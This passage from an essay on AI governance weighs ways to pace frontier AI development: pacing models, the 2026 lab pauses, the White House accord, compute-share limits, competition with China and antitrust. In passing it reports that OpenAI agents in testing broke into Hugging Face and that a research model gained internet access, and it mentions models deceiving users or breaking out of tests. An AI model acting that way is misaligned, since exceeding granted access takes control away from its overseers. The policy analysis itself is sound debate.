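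In the starting case, with a 15% discount rate and a constant hazard above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to 4.7 years at a hazard of 7%, but only about one year at 5.5%. If capability takes more from the rival, as in the third row of the table, the limit at 7% drops to 3.1 years. Below a hazard of 5%, pacing fails even with full openness.

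The result that years of secrecy are tolerable comes from a version of the model in which a system can earn money or cause a disaster only after its release. But labs use unreleased models in their own research, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face. A hidden model that speeds up research would also let its owner's lead keep growing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, to track unreleased models. This would shorten the delay only if the evaluators' findings reached rivals or a government able to respond on the rivals' behalf.

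### What the labs did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the Center for AI Safety was still criticizing the decision in a November statement. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing the frontier.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had also changed his mind. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

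OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company described the later pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and have a committee of each board review the results. The steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of making them law.

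None of these steps limits how fast a lab may go. The audit reports go to each company's own board, so its rivals may learn nothing from them. In Gan's model, labs still race under rules that leave them free to choose their speed. At the same meeting, Trump encouraged investment by backing a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

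Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei still called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

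Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median at two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run can use any better methods the company finds.

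By the same forecasts, the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but the ranking makes sense because a wait before using each new model interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research, while postponing one training run mostly doesn't.

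Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a lab that pauses training is giving anything up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another used a version of Tan's saviour premium to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Any lab that trusts itself more than its rivals could make the same argument.

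The pauses of 2026 show that labs can tolerate short delays. But they are weak evidence that rivals will hold back together, because OpenAI was responding to its own accidents and Anthropic's delay was shorter than the usual gap between labs.

### What a pause buys and what it costs

A pause preserves the option to train or release a model later, which is useful only if the lab might change its plans in the meantime. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if necessary, which makes the delay more useful than a pause that ends on a fixed date regardless of what the lab finds.

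Belief in predictable scaling weakens the commercial case for waiting but not the safety case, because a loss curve doesn't show whether a model will deceive its users or break out of a test. The safety case has grown stronger as models have improved. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about alignment because the models were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way. He thinks spending an extra year or two now studying current models could greatly reduce the danger.

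Suppose a new model would earn a lab $30 billion if it is sound, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost the lab $100 billion. Releasing it now would bring in $17 billion on average. Three months of testing would catch the flaw half the time, saving $5 billion on average. But the delay would cost $6 billion: $1 billion in postponed income, $3 billion in customers lost to a rival, and $2 billion in compute the lab must pay for but can't use. The lab therefore releases the model without the testing.

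If the rival also has to wait, the lab loses no customers to it, so the delay costs $3 billion and the lab does the tests. If the rival doesn't wait but the lab can earn $2 billion by using the spare compute elsewhere, the delay costs $4 billion and the lab still does the tests. Either a common rule or a good alternative use for the chips can therefore make a pause worthwhile for the lab. Neither makes the lab count the harm that a flawed model would do to other people.

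If chips have to earn 40% of their price each year, leaving $50 billion of them idle for six weeks costs about $2.3 billion. A lab with fixed commitments, like Anthropic, has a strong reason to use its chips for something else during a pause. If it uses them for more capability research, the pause costs it little but also gains it little time. If it uses them for safety research, it earns nothing from them right away but may learn more before it has to decide.

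Investors make a long pause even more costly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Mills argues that labs must keep producing better models to justify their valuations. If shareholders expect regular improvements from more compute, they may take a missed release as a sign of trouble even when the lab delayed it for safety.

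The freedom to decide later also has a drawback in a race, because a lab that can pause but hasn't promised to gives its rivals no assurance that it will. When Anthropic dropped its commitments in February, it kept more room to respond to events but removed one reason for its rivals to expect restraint from it.

### Limiting the share of compute for capability research

A rule could deal with idle chips by limiting what labs use them for. Larsen and Dean propose that each lab keep a record of every computing job, including the chip-hours it used and who ran it. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Any research that helps both safety and capability would count as capability work.

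The lab would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the report. Larsen and Dean want labs to publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports or under dedicated regulation. They think basic checks would not be enough to verify a slowdown, but that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

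In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. The lab can keep paying for its chips because they still earn money. But if every lab did this at once, compute for customers would more than double and its price would probably fall.

Such a cut would slow progress by a smaller proportion than it reduces research compute. If speed rises with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces speed by 45%. A fixed share also permits more research each year as total compute grows. A lab whose total compute triples annually would return to its old amount of capability research after about 13 months. To hold the pace down for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the amount of compute instead.

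Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. This is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which capability never gets ahead of safety. But it requires measuring how safe a model is, and Lifland expects such judgements to be contested given the state of the science. He thinks limits on research compute are more promising. They need no agreed measure of safety, though regulators still have to guess how strict to make them.

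### Foreign rivals, antitrust law and incumbents

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If Chinese labs keep up their speed, that lead limits the total delay American labs can accept before being overtaken. With a nine-month lead, American labs could stop for nine months or go at half speed for eighteen, since either would set them back nine months. The year or two Amodei hopes for would use up the whole lead or more.

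The limit is looser if Chinese labs depend on copying American models or buying American chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, and a shorter estimate makes a purely domestic rule look much more useful.

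US antitrust law is an obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly can look like an agreement to restrict supply. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no agreement, since each responds only to what it sees the other do, and American law generally doesn't forbid that by itself. But when racing and pacing are both possible outcomes, the firms have to expect the same one, and the obvious way to ensure that is to talk. If a law bound each lab directly, the labs wouldn't need to agree.

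Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for such laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for safety and transparency laws that wouldn't shield leading companies from competition. Smaller firms would also find compliance costs harder to bear.

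A slowdown can erase the leader's advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the firm behind races until it catches up. A rule that held every lab to the same speed would instead preserve the existing gaps. Regulators could avoid this by limiting only the labs at the frontier, but the leaders would then have less reason to support the rule, and more labs would reach the point where the danger begins.
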